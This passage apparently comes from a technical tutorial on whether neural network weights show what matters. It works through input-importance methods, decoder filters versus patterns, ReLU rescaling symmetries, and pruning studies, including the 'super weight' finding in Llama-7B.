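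When x is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, the neuron with the bias of −2 is still off, so only the positive path is active and the slope is 2. Once x passes 1, both neurons are on, the two paths cancel, and the output stays at 2. The signed sum of zero is therefore wrong only between 0 and 1, the only range where changing x changes the output. Koenen and Wright mention a version of the method for individual examples, which multiplies the sum by the input's value, but this also gives zero for every x.

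Changing the bias of −2 to 0 turns the network into ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x), which is zero for every x, even though all the weights stay the same. To compare the methods, we add a second input, y, to both networks. It feeds its own ReLU neuron with a weight of 1, and that neuron has no bias and a weight of 0.1 to the output.

| Quantity | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.1 |
| Garson's share, output weights cancelled | 67% | 33% |
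| Garson's share, output weights kept | 95% | 5% |
| Rise in output as the input goes from 0 to 1, with the bias at −2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Rise in output as the input goes from 0 to 1, with the bias at 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Garson's method ranks the inputs correctly when the bias is −2, and the signed sum ranks them correctly when the bias is 0. The two networks have identical weights, so no method that uses only the weights can rank the inputs correctly in both.

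The sizes of the weights can still give an upper limit on the local slope. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, multiply the absolute weights along each path and add the products, much as Garson did but without turning them into shares. They prove that the result is such a limit for any activation function whose own slope never exceeds 1, including ReLU and the S-shaped function.

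In the example, the limit is 4 for x and 0.1 for y. The steepest slope that x reaches is 2 in one network and 0 in the other, so we can infer little from a large limit. The limit for y is more useful because it guarantees that changing y by one unit moves the output by at most 0.1. Shares don't provide this guarantee, since an input can have a large share of a very small total.

### Tests with known answers

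A 2003 review used a real ecological dataset to compare eight ways of ranking inputs. It couldn't establish which method was most accurate because nobody knew the true importance of the variables. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, reran the comparison on simulated data. They chose the numerical relationships between the variables, so they knew the correct ranking, and they repeated the test on many random samples.

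The connection-weight method was the most accurate. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only method that consistently ranked every variable correctly, while the others ranked only the first few correctly, or none. Garson's method was the least accurate, although ecologists used it more than any other.

This is good evidence that the signs matter. But Olden had helped to develop the method that did best, and a simulation can't fully support the paper's recommendation to use it on other data. The signed sum works well when a network is close to linear over the range of its data, and f(x) shows how it can fail when the network isn't.

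Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, replaced one input at a time with random values and recorded how much worse the predictions became, without reading the weights. On simulated data that included linear, nonlinear and strongly correlated relationships, this method ranked the inputs at least as well as the connection-weight method. The method needs data and many runs of the network, but its results reflect the whole network, including the biases and activation functions.

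An earlier experiment by Kingston and colleagues shows how far the signed sum can go wrong in a trained network. They generated a series of numbers in which each value depends on three earlier ones, plus random noise:

> x(t) = 0.3 x(t−1) − 0.6 x(t−4) − 0.5 x(t−9) + noise

They then trained networks to predict the next value. One network got only the three relevant inputs and had no middle neurons. Its weights were 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true coefficients. Another got the previous 15 values and had two middle neurons. Its largest signed sums, 3.50 and 3.53, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which do not directly affect the next value. The largest sum for a relevant input was −1.34. The two networks had almost the same prediction error, 0.544 and 0.542.

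Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that its prediction error did not reveal the mistake. That may be partly true, but plots of the two networks' outputs almost coincided. If a one-unit change in either irrelevant input changed the output by about 3.5, the plots would have looked very different. The sums probably exaggerated their influence, as the sum for A does in Beck's example.

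They also used a statistical test to remove unnecessary inputs. They shuffled the target values, retrained the network many times, and kept only the inputs whose signed sum beat 95% of the sums from shuffled data. After four to seven rounds, depending on the training algorithm, this correctly left three inputs and no middle neurons. The result was a linear model, whose weights are easy to interpret.

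Garson's method is still used despite its poor result. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* uses it to rank influences on happiness, with a formula that matches neither version above. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* uses it to decide which of two electrical currents matters more for measuring each of two chemicals.

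### Metres and kilometres

Ranking inputs by their slopes can mislead even when the slopes are correct, because the size of a slope depends on the units of its input. Suppose a linear model predicts the number of fish in a stream from its altitude in metres and its temperature in degrees, with weights of −0.01 and −2. Temperature seems to matter 200 times as much as altitude. Measuring altitude in kilometres instead changes its weight to −10, so altitude seems to matter more, although the model's predictions stay the same.

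The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Each weight then gives the effect of a typical change in its input. If altitude has a standard deviation of 300 metres and temperature has one of 2 degrees, the standardised weights are −3 and −4, whichever units the ecologist started with.

Standardised weights depend on the sample. Among streams that all lie at about the same altitude, the standardised weight for altitude would be close to zero, even if the effect of each metre were unchanged. The input that matters most can therefore differ depending on whether we consider a change of one unit or the variation in a particular dataset. Weights in a nonlinear network need the same care, because an input's scale affects every path that starts from it. Beck warns against comparing connection-weight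 scores between models.

### A brain decoder that gives weight to noise

Neuroscientists face a different problem when they read the weights of a decoder, a model that takes in recordings of brain activity and estimates, for example, whether a person is imagining moving the left hand or the right. Each input, or channel, might come from one electrode on the scalp. For years, many researchers took a large weight on a channel as a sign that the corresponding part of the brain was involved in the task.

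Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this doesn't follow. Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest together with strong noise, such as the person's heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the same noise:

> x₁ = signal + noise
>
> x₂ = noise

The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and recovers the signal exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so channel 2's weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's even though channel 2 contains no signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It doesn't help predict the target by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

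A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the average reading on channel 1 differs between two tasks, while the average on channel 2 is the same for both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so when noise pushes one reading up, the other tends to be low. The best linear decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and this time both weights are positive. Including channel 2 improves the decoder, whose output has a correlation of 0.92 with the task, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

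Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on decoder weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

The weights are more misleading when the channels share more of their noise. If channel 2 also has some noise of its own, it becomes a less accurate record of the noise in channel 1, and the best decoder gives it a weight closer to zero. Let D be the variance of the shared noise and E the variance of channel 2's own noise. If channel 1 has a weight of 1, the best weight on channel 2 is −D / (D + E). This is −1 when channel 2 has no noise of its own and −0.5 when the two variances are equal.

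### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between two sets of numbers. A filter is the decoder's list of weights, which specifies how to combine the channels to estimate the signal. A pattern specifies how strongly the estimated signal appears in each channel. The filter leads from the recordings to the signal, and the pattern leads back from the signal to the recordings:

> estimated signal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
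>
> xᵢ = aᵢ × (estimated signal) + remaining noise

In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A researcher needs the pattern to find where the signal is.

A filter can be converted into a pattern using the covariances of the data, which measure how much two quantities vary together. Assume that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the estimated signal. The covariance of channel i with the estimated signal is then aᵢ times the variance of the estimated signal, so:

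> aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, estimated signal) / Var(estimated signal)

For a decoder that estimates several signals at once, the same calculation in matrix form is:

> A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

W holds the filters and A holds the patterns. Σₓ contains the covariances between channels, and Σₛ contains those between the estimated signals.

In the example with the larger weight on channel 2, the filter is proportional to (1, 2). Channel 2 has a covariance of −0.30 with channel 1 and a variance of 0.15, so its entry in the pattern is proportional to −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0. This correctly indicates that the estimated signal doesn't appear in channel 2.

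The conversion requires a linear decoder, and none of the decoder's estimated signals can be a weighted sum of the others. The researcher's definition of a pattern must also include the assumption about the remaining noise. Even then, errors in the decoder's estimates carry over into the pattern. For example, if the estimated signal still contains some heartbeat, channels that record the heartbeat will show up in the pattern.

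A researcher can read the filter as a pattern only in special cases. For one signal, the channels must be uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings. The channels must also have equal variances for the relative sizes of the weights to be right.

To see how much the distinction matters, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, made up of 10% signal, 60% activity from a single distracting source and 30% other noise. They compared each decoder's weights with the true pattern of the signal, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The weights of an ordinary decoder had a correlation of 0.44. Penalising large weights during training, a common way to make models simpler and more reliable, raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Patterns converted from the weights had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

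All the filters had large weights in one corner of the grid of channels, which contained only the distracting source. These weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a test of statistical significance. They were useful to the decoder, but they didn't show where the signal was.

Haufe and colleagues found a similar result in real scalp recordings of a person resting with eyes closed. They extracted five rhythms and checked whether a single source in the brain could explain each one. The best-fitting source had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with the pattern, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filter.

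The conversion is unnecessary for some decoders. If a researcher fits a linear decoder by ordinary least squares to one known target, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with that target, which the researcher could have calculated one channel at a time without training a decoder. Correlation is an imperfect substitute for covariance because it also depends on the noise in each channel. In the simulation, correlations with the target scored 0.87 because they dropped sharply where the signal and the distracting source overlapped.

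### Where the signal is and what the decoder uses

The filter is still needed to describe the decoder. In the heartbeat example, the pattern gives channel 2 a value of zero, but deleting channel 2 would leave the decoder with the signal and all the noise. Channel 2's weight of −1 correctly describes how the decoder works, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of what the channel contains.

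A large weight from an input to a neural network might likewise mean that the input carries useful information, or that the network uses it to cancel something unwanted in another input. Haufe and colleagues note that nonlinear models have the same problem, but their matrix formula doesn't carry over. They discuss a more general measure, the feature importance ranking measure. It averages the model's output at each value of an input, and scores the input by the standard deviation of those averages. Channel 2 in the heartbeat example scores zero if the signal and the noise are independent, because the average output is the same at every value of x₂. The measure also distinguishes the two ReLU networks above, as long as x varies between 0 and 1 in the data.

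This measure can still give a high score to an input the network doesn't use, if that input is correlated with one it does use. The pattern has the same limitation, because if two brain processes tend to occur together, a pattern for one will also include channels that record the other.

Correlated inputs also make weights unreliable for ranking. Suppose two thermometers in a stream always agree. A linear model could predict the same number of fish from 3T₁, from T₁ + 2T₂, or from 100T₁ − 97T₂, where the large weights almost cancel. The data can't be used to determine which version is right. A penalty on the squares of the weights would favour 1.5T₁ + 1.5T₂, but that choice would come from the penalty rather than from any evidence about the stream.

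Researchers are still looking for ways around this. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) changes the training, giving some examples more weight than others to reduce the effect of correlations between inputs. Its simulations for neural networks use 1,000 inputs and 50,000 examples, with different patterns of correlation, and score the inputs by local slopes instead of the network's weights.

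## Two networks with different weights and identical behaviour

If an ecologist measures distance in kilometres instead of metres, the weight on distance in their model changes a thousandfold, but the predictions stay the same. Hidden neurons, those between a network's input and output, have no agreed units. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a hidden neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's behaviour. The size of a single weight therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

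### Rescaling one neuron

Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights of 1 and −2, a bias of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. It contributes this to the next neuron:

> 3 × ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2)

Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10, and the outgoing weight by 0.1, gives:

> 0.3 × ReLU(10x₁ − 20x₂ + 20)

If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, the original neuron has an activation of 3 and contributes 3 × 3 = 9. The rescaled one has an activation of 30 and contributes 0.3 × 30 = 9.

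They agree on every other input too, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. If z is positive, both sides equal cz, and otherwise both are zero. The factor of 10 therefore passes through the ReLU and cancels the 0.1. The bias has to scale with the weights, or the neuron would switch on at a different point.

The outgoing weight is the largest of the three weights in the original and the smallest in the rescaled copy. So ranking the weights by size gives different results for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

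### Every hidden neuron at once

Each hidden ReLU neuron has its own free factor. If neuron A has a factor of c and neuron B has a factor of d, the weight from A to B is multiplied by d/c. A non-zero weight between two hidden neurons can therefore be rescaled to any non-zero size, but its sign stays the same. The input and output neurons have no free factor, since changing their scale would change the data or the answer.

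In a convolutional network, the factor applies to a whole channel. All 25 weights in one of InceptionV1's curve-detector grids would grow or shrink together, which preserves the arch shape but not the relative strength of two grids from different earlier neurons.

The order of neurons within a layer is also arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights and biases, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, so there is no reason to expect neuron 89 in one network to match neuron 89 in another with the same design.

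This matters to researchers who want to merge two models by averaging their weights. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) first line up the two models using changes that don't affect how either one behaves. Afterwards, a large image model kept more than 69% accuracy on a standard test at every mixture of the two sets of weights.

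Separately trained networks differ by more than the order and scale of their neurons. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. When the join could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. A join that could mix neurons freely did significantly better.

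### Folding in the normalisation

Many networks have normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range. One common type, RMSNorm, divides a layer's activations by their root mean square and then multiplies each one by a learned number called its gain. The next layer's weights multiply the result, so only the product of gain and weight affects the output. A gain of 4 followed by a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 2.

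Li and Shen therefore multiply each gain into the weights that follow it and drop the gains, which leaves the model's output unchanged. LayerNorm, an older type of normalisation, also subtracts the average activation and adds a learned bias, and they fold both into neighbouring weights and biases. Comparing weights without first multiplying in the gains leaves out a factor that can differ for every neuron.

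Batch normalisation standardises each neuron's pre-activation using the mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by 10 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 10, so the standardised value stays the same without any change to the outgoing weights. The overall size of the incoming weights then does not affect what the network computes.

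Training settings can determine that size instead. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For AdamW, a popular training algorithm that uses it, *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) gives a formula for the length at which a neuron's list of weights settles:

> length = √(ηC / 2λ)

Here η is the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step), λ is the strength of the weight decay and C is the number of weights in the list. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight has a size of about 0.07, whatever the neuron detects.

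### Smooth and gated activation functions

Rescaling works only if multiplying a neuron's pre-activation by a factor multiplies its output by the same factor. The S-shaped sigmoid doesn't meet this condition, because its output never exceeds 1, however large the pre-activation. Tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero, has a different symmetry: tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The same flip works for a sigmoid neuron if we also add each original outgoing weight to the bias of the neuron it feeds, since sigmoid(z) = 1 − sigmoid(−z).

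GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, but rescaling a GELU neuron's weights does not preserve its behaviour exactly. GELU(z) is almost equal to z for large positive z, so multiplying the incoming weights by a factor would require dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor, as with ReLU. This would change the shape of the curve near zero. When the incoming weights are scaled up, each contribution changes by at most 0.17 times the original outgoing weight.

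Many recent language models use gated units. A gated unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other (the value). Because the value is linear in the inputs, Li and Shen can multiply its incoming weights by any nonzero number and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output.

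| Activation function | Exact factors for one neuron, other than 1 | Can signs flip? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Any positive number | No |
| Tanh | −1 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | −1, with a change to the next biases | Yes |
| GELU | None | No |
| Gated unit, value weights | Any number except 0 | Yes |

Where signs can flip, a single positive weight can't be called excitatory without looking at the other weights of the same neuron.

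Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also pass information between layers in a running vector called the residual stream. Once the gains are folded in, Li and Shen can rotate this vector throughout the model if they also rotate the weights that write to it and read from it to match. This can change the size and sign of nearly all those weights. But the product of a matrix that writes to the stream and one that reads from it stays the same, which is a reason to look at these products, called virtual weights, rather than the raw weights.

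The limits on mixing also help explain why single neurons are worth studying. A linear layer would allow any invertible mixing of its neurons, so no neuron would be special. ReLU allows only reordering and rescaling, which keep neurons separate. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating a ReLU layer's activations, so that each new unit is a mixture of neurons, left fewer units interpretable. Rotation made no such difference in similar layers without the ReLU.

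### Is the list complete?

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, for ReLU networks, positive rescaling and reordering of neurons are the only general rules for changing the weights without changing the function. A general rule here must work for any starting weights and meet a strict smoothness condition. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks, and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

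Each hidden neuron's free scaling factor reduces the number of parameters needed to describe the function by one. The small EPFL network has eight weights and five biases. If its four hidden neurons use ReLU, 13 − 4 = 9 numbers are enough to describe nearby functions. The hidden neurons can also be put in any of 24 orders without changing the function.

Some networks can have additional freedom in their weights, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls accidental. For example, if a neuron is off for every possible input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's behaviour.

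For most other architectures, the question is open. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) also study weight changes that preserve the output only on a chosen batch of data, and they find some in pretrained transformers. One construction applies to a layer with more neurons than the batch has examples. It changes one neuron and adjusts the outgoing weights of others to compensate.

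Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 on the only test input, and both have an outgoing weight of 1, so their weighted sum is 3. Outgoing weights of −1 and 5 also give 3, although the first weight has changed sign. The two sums would probably differ on another input, so two networks that match on a small test set may have much less in common than two that match on every input.

### What rescaling leaves alone

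Positive rescaling preserves the sign of every weight and whether each ReLU neuron is on or off for a given input. It also preserves the product of the weights along any path from input to output, because each hidden neuron's factor multiplies one weight on the path and divides the next. In the example above, the paths from the two inputs have products of 1 × 3 = 3 and −2 × 3 = −6. In the rescaled copy, the products are 10 × 0.3 = 3 and −20 × 0.3 = −6.

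The connection-weight method for ranking inputs adds up these products, so rescaling doesn't affect it. Rescaling does affect the version of Garson's method that keeps the output weights. In the network where that version gave x 95% of the importance and y 5%, y's neuron had an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Changing these to 0.01 and 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but the method now gives x 17% and y 83%.

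For a single connection, one can multiply the weight by the typical size of the earlier activation, which gives a typical contribution. The earlier neuron's factor cancels, so this is a fair way to compare the weights into one neuron. To compare weights into different neurons, we also need to remove the later neuron's factor:

> comparable weight = weight × (typical earlier activation) / (typical later pre-activation)

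This works like standardising the ecologist's inputs, and it likewise depends on which data we use to decide what is typical.

Deleting a connection (ablation) also has the same effect in both copies, because a weight of zero stays zero after rescaling. But pruning by size, which removes the smallest weights, could remove different connections from the two copies, even though they behave identically.

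### The same function, trained further

Rescaled copies of a network behave identically only until training resumes. Suppose a neuron has an input of 1 and one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. If the loss falls by one unit for each unit the output rises, a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises each weight by 0.1 times the other weight. Both weights become 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21.

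In a copy with weights of 10 and 0.1, the output also starts at 1. The same step adds 0.01 to the larger weight and 1 to the smaller, making them 10.01 and 1.1, and the output rises to about 11.

In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) showed that networks computing the same function can train very differently. Before training networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons, they rescaled neurons at random, typically by a factor of around ten, without changing the function. Ordinary training did far worse on the rescaled copies, and in many cases the error was too high to fit on their graphs. Their own method adjusts each weight's step using the products along the paths through that weight. Training with it went identically from both starting points, and was often faster than ordinary training even without the rescaling.

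*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses the symmetry to challenge a popular explanation of why networks do well on new data, which is that training finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. For example, suppose the loss is ½(uv − 1)², where u and v are the weights into and out of a neuron that is on. At u = v = 1, the curvature in the direction of each weight is 1. At u = 10 and v = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the curvature in the direction of v is u² = 100.

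Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make almost any minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the network's performance on new data. Sharpness measured this way therefore can't explain that performance. The same objection applies to explaining what a network does by the size of its raw weights, because rescaling changes those too.

### Does training settle the scale?

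In practice, nobody rescales trained networks at random, and training itself tends to favour some scales over others. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that this difference stays constant for every hidden neuron during an idealised form of training:

> (sum of squared incoming weights) − (sum of squared outgoing weights)

During training, the sum of a ReLU neuron's squared incoming weights, including its bias, changes at the same rate as the sum of its squared outgoing weights, so the difference between them stays constant. Each weight moves against the slope of the loss with respect to it, so its square changes at a rate of −2 × weight × slope. An incoming weight's slope is the earlier activation times g, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's pre-activation z. Adding up weight × slope over the incoming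 weights therefore gives g × z. Over the outgoing weights, the same calculation gives the neuron's activation times the slope of the loss with respect to that activation. When the neuron is on, its activation equals z and the two slopes are equal, so both results are g × z. When it is off, both are zero.

If all the weights start small, the difference between the layers' total squared weights starts small and stays small while the weights grow. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network whose layers started with total squared weights of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the totals were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The gap between the first two layers had hardly changed, but it had become small compared with the totals.

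The theorem requires ReLU or a similar activation function, and plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, showed that with ordinary steps, and under some assumptions, the error is proportional to the square of the step size but can build up over many steps. They also looked for a similar law in a simplified version of Adam, the algorithm on which AdamW is based, and found none except when each layer has a single weight. Language models are usually trained with algorithms in this family, so we can conclude little about their weights from the theorem.

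Weight decay pushes more directly towards balance, at least with plain gradient descent, where it acts as a penalty on the sum of squared weights. For the neuron at the start of this section, the squared incoming weights, including the bias, sum to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and the squared outgoing weight is also 9, for a total of 18. In the rescaled copy, these are 900 and 0.09. The total is lowest when the incoming and outgoing sums are equal, so the original has the smallest penalty of all the rescaled versions of this neuron. Marcotte and colleagues found that under gradient descent with weight decay, any initial imbalance fades and disappears at the optimum.

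Balance makes it safer to compare whole neurons. If a balanced neuron has only small outgoing weights, its incoming weights must also be small in total, so it has little effect unless its inputs are large. Without balance, large incoming weights could make up for small outgoing ones.

Balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't make individual weights a reliable measure of influence, because the activations can still differ. Suppose two ReLU neurons, P and Q, each have no bias, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2. P's input is typically 5 and Q's is typically 0.1. Both neurons are balanced, but P typically contributes 20 to the next neuron and Q contributes 0.4.

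## Removing weights to see which ones matter

Engineers have long deleted weights to make networks smaller and faster. This practice, called pruning, also tests on a large scale which weights matter. Engineers usually prune individual weights, but researchers have also pruned virtual weights.

Removing a network's small weights generally does little harm, up to a point, as expected if larger weights have more influence. The same idea predicts that removing large weights does serious harm, but this fails in some large language models, where removing a single weight can do more harm than removing thousands of larger ones.

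### Deleting the smallest weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes its use on AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million parameters. The pruned network kept a ninth of them and was just as accurate. Another image classifier, VGG-16, kept a twelfth.

The researchers measured accuracy after retraining the pruned AlexNet. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours to train the original network. During retraining, the remaining weights can change to compensate for the deleted ones, so the result is not strong evidence that the deleted weights, about 89% of the total, did almost nothing in the original network.

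Suppose a model uses the two thermometers that always agree to predict the number of fish as T₁ + 2T₂. Deleting the smaller weight leaves 2T₂, which is a third too low. Retraining then changes the 2 to a 3, which makes the predictions as good as before. The model can therefore do without T₁, even though T₁ supplied a third of every prediction in the original.

### Predicting the damage

Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the loss each time would take far too long. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the damage from the shape of the loss around the trained network instead. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by approximately:

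> g × δ + ½ × h × δ²

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, and h is the curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, so:

> change in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

When training has reached a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero and only the second term is left:

> Optimal Brain Damage score = ½ × h × w²

A small weight can get a higher score than a large one if the loss curves much more sharply in the small weight's direction.

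The curvature h also depends on the earlier neuron's activation, a. Changing a weight by δ changes the next neuron's pre-activation by δ × a, so on a single input h is a² × c, where c is the curvature of the loss with respect to that pre-activation. The score becomes ½ × c × (w × a)², where w × a is the weight's contribution. The method therefore multiplies the squared contribution by a measure of how much the loss responds, then averages the result over the training data.

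To predict the effect of deleting many weights, Le Cun and colleagues added up the individual scores, which ignores any interaction between the weights. They tested this on a network with 2,578 parameters that reads handwritten digits. Deleting the lowest-scoring parameters first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest first, and random deletion raised it far more than either. The predicted loss agreed well with the actual loss until about 800 parameters, or 30%, were gone. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before after losing about 1,500.

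### Weight times activation

A more recent method, Wanda, leaves out the curvature. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, run the network on a small sample of text and score each weight by its size multiplied by the norm of the activation it receives:

> Wanda score = |w| × √(sum of a² over the sample)

Wanda scores each weight by the overall size of its contributions across a sample of inputs. It compares only weights that feed the same neuron, and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Rescaling hidden neurons can reorder the weights by size without changing the network's behaviour, but it doesn't change which weights Wanda deletes.

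A small case shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias has three inputs, P, Q and R, with weights of 3, −2 and 1. On one example the inputs are 1, 0 and 8, so the pre-activation is 3 + 0 + 8 = 11 and the neuron is on. On another they are 2, 10 and 0, so the pre-activation is 6 − 20 + 0 = −14 and the neuron is off. Suppose its outputs, 11 and 0, equal the targets, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over the two examples. Then c is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

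| Quantity | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wanda score | 6.7 | 20 | 8 |
| Optimal Brain Damage score | 4.5 | 0 | 32 |
| Actual rise in loss after deletion | 4.5 | 18 | 32 |

Each method ranks a different weight first, and none gets the whole order right. Ranking by size reverses the true order. Wanda puts Q first because Q makes the largest contribution, −20, although −6 would have been enough to keep the neuron off. Optimal Brain Damage gives Q a score of zero because a slight change to its weight would leave the neuron off in the second example. But deleting Q raises the pre-activation there to 6, which switches the neuron on and adds ½ × 6² = 18 to the loss.

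### Pruning language models

Retraining a model with billions of weights is usually too expensive, so researchers often prune language models without retraining them. Skipping this step also makes the results better evidence about the original network.

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested Wanda on Meta's Llama and Llama 2 language models. It did significantly better than magnitude pruning and about as well as a recent method that also adjusts the remaining weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes magnitude pruning as effective for smaller networks but poor for large ones. This is probably because a few activations in language models are consistently much larger than the rest. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish language model, points out that Wanda naturally keeps the weights that receive these large activations.

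Small weights are mostly expendable. Magnitude pruning can remove 30–50% of the weights in a pretrained transformer without retraining, but performance collapses beyond a certain threshold, according to earlier work summarised in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026).

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, looked for the weights that a model can't lose, the opposite of what pruning methods look for. They scored each weight by −g × w, the term that Optimal Brain Damage drops. The slope g averages to zero over the training data at a minimum of the loss, but it needn't be zero on a particular set of test problems. Removing about 1,500 weights from Llama 3.2 3B, or one in every two million, brought its performance on most of the tests close to zero.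 Removing the same number chosen by weight alone or by slope alone did far less harm.

However, the score's sign poorly predicts whether deleting a weight will raise or lower the loss. By the formula, deleting weights with a large positive score should raise the loss, and deleting those with a large negative score should lower it, but deleting either group made the models collapse. A formula that works for small changes can fail when thousands of weights are removed entirely at once.

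### One weight among billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a weight's size can be a poor guide to its importance. Removing a single weight from Llama-7B, which has about seven billion, leaves the model producing gibberish. The paper calls this a super weight. Removing 7,000 of the largest other weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, did less damage.

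The table gives the average accuracy on seven tasks, where guessing would score about 30%, and the perplexity on two collections of text. Perplexity is a form of the loss, and a perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 7.08 | 5.67 |
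| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 763.65 | 1,211.11 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 7.57 | 6.08 |

Removing the super weight lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, while removing the 7,000 others lowered it by less than one. It also changed the model's predictions. The original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% after "Summer is hot. Winter is", but without the super weight its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Common words and punctuation generally became more likely, and commas became about ten times as likely as before.

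Yu and colleagues found the weight by looking at activations. Each layer of Llama contains a set of hidden neurons that read from the residual stream and write back to it through a matrix of outgoing weights, the down projection. In most layers nothing stands out. In the third layer of Llama-7B, hidden neuron 7003 has an exceptionally large activation, and so does entry 3968 of the output. When one activation and one weight are both far larger than usual, their product dominates the sum:

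> output entry ≈ weight × activation

The two spikes therefore show that the weight is the one linking neuron 7003 to entry 3968. The search needs only one prompt. To look for more super weights, Yu and colleagues removed the first and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the most in any model was six. Versions tuned to follow instructions had them in the same places.

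### How one weight can have so much effect

Multiplying the weight by the activation produces a very large value, the super activation, in one entry of the residual stream. Later layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so the value persists through the rest of the model at about the same size, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%.

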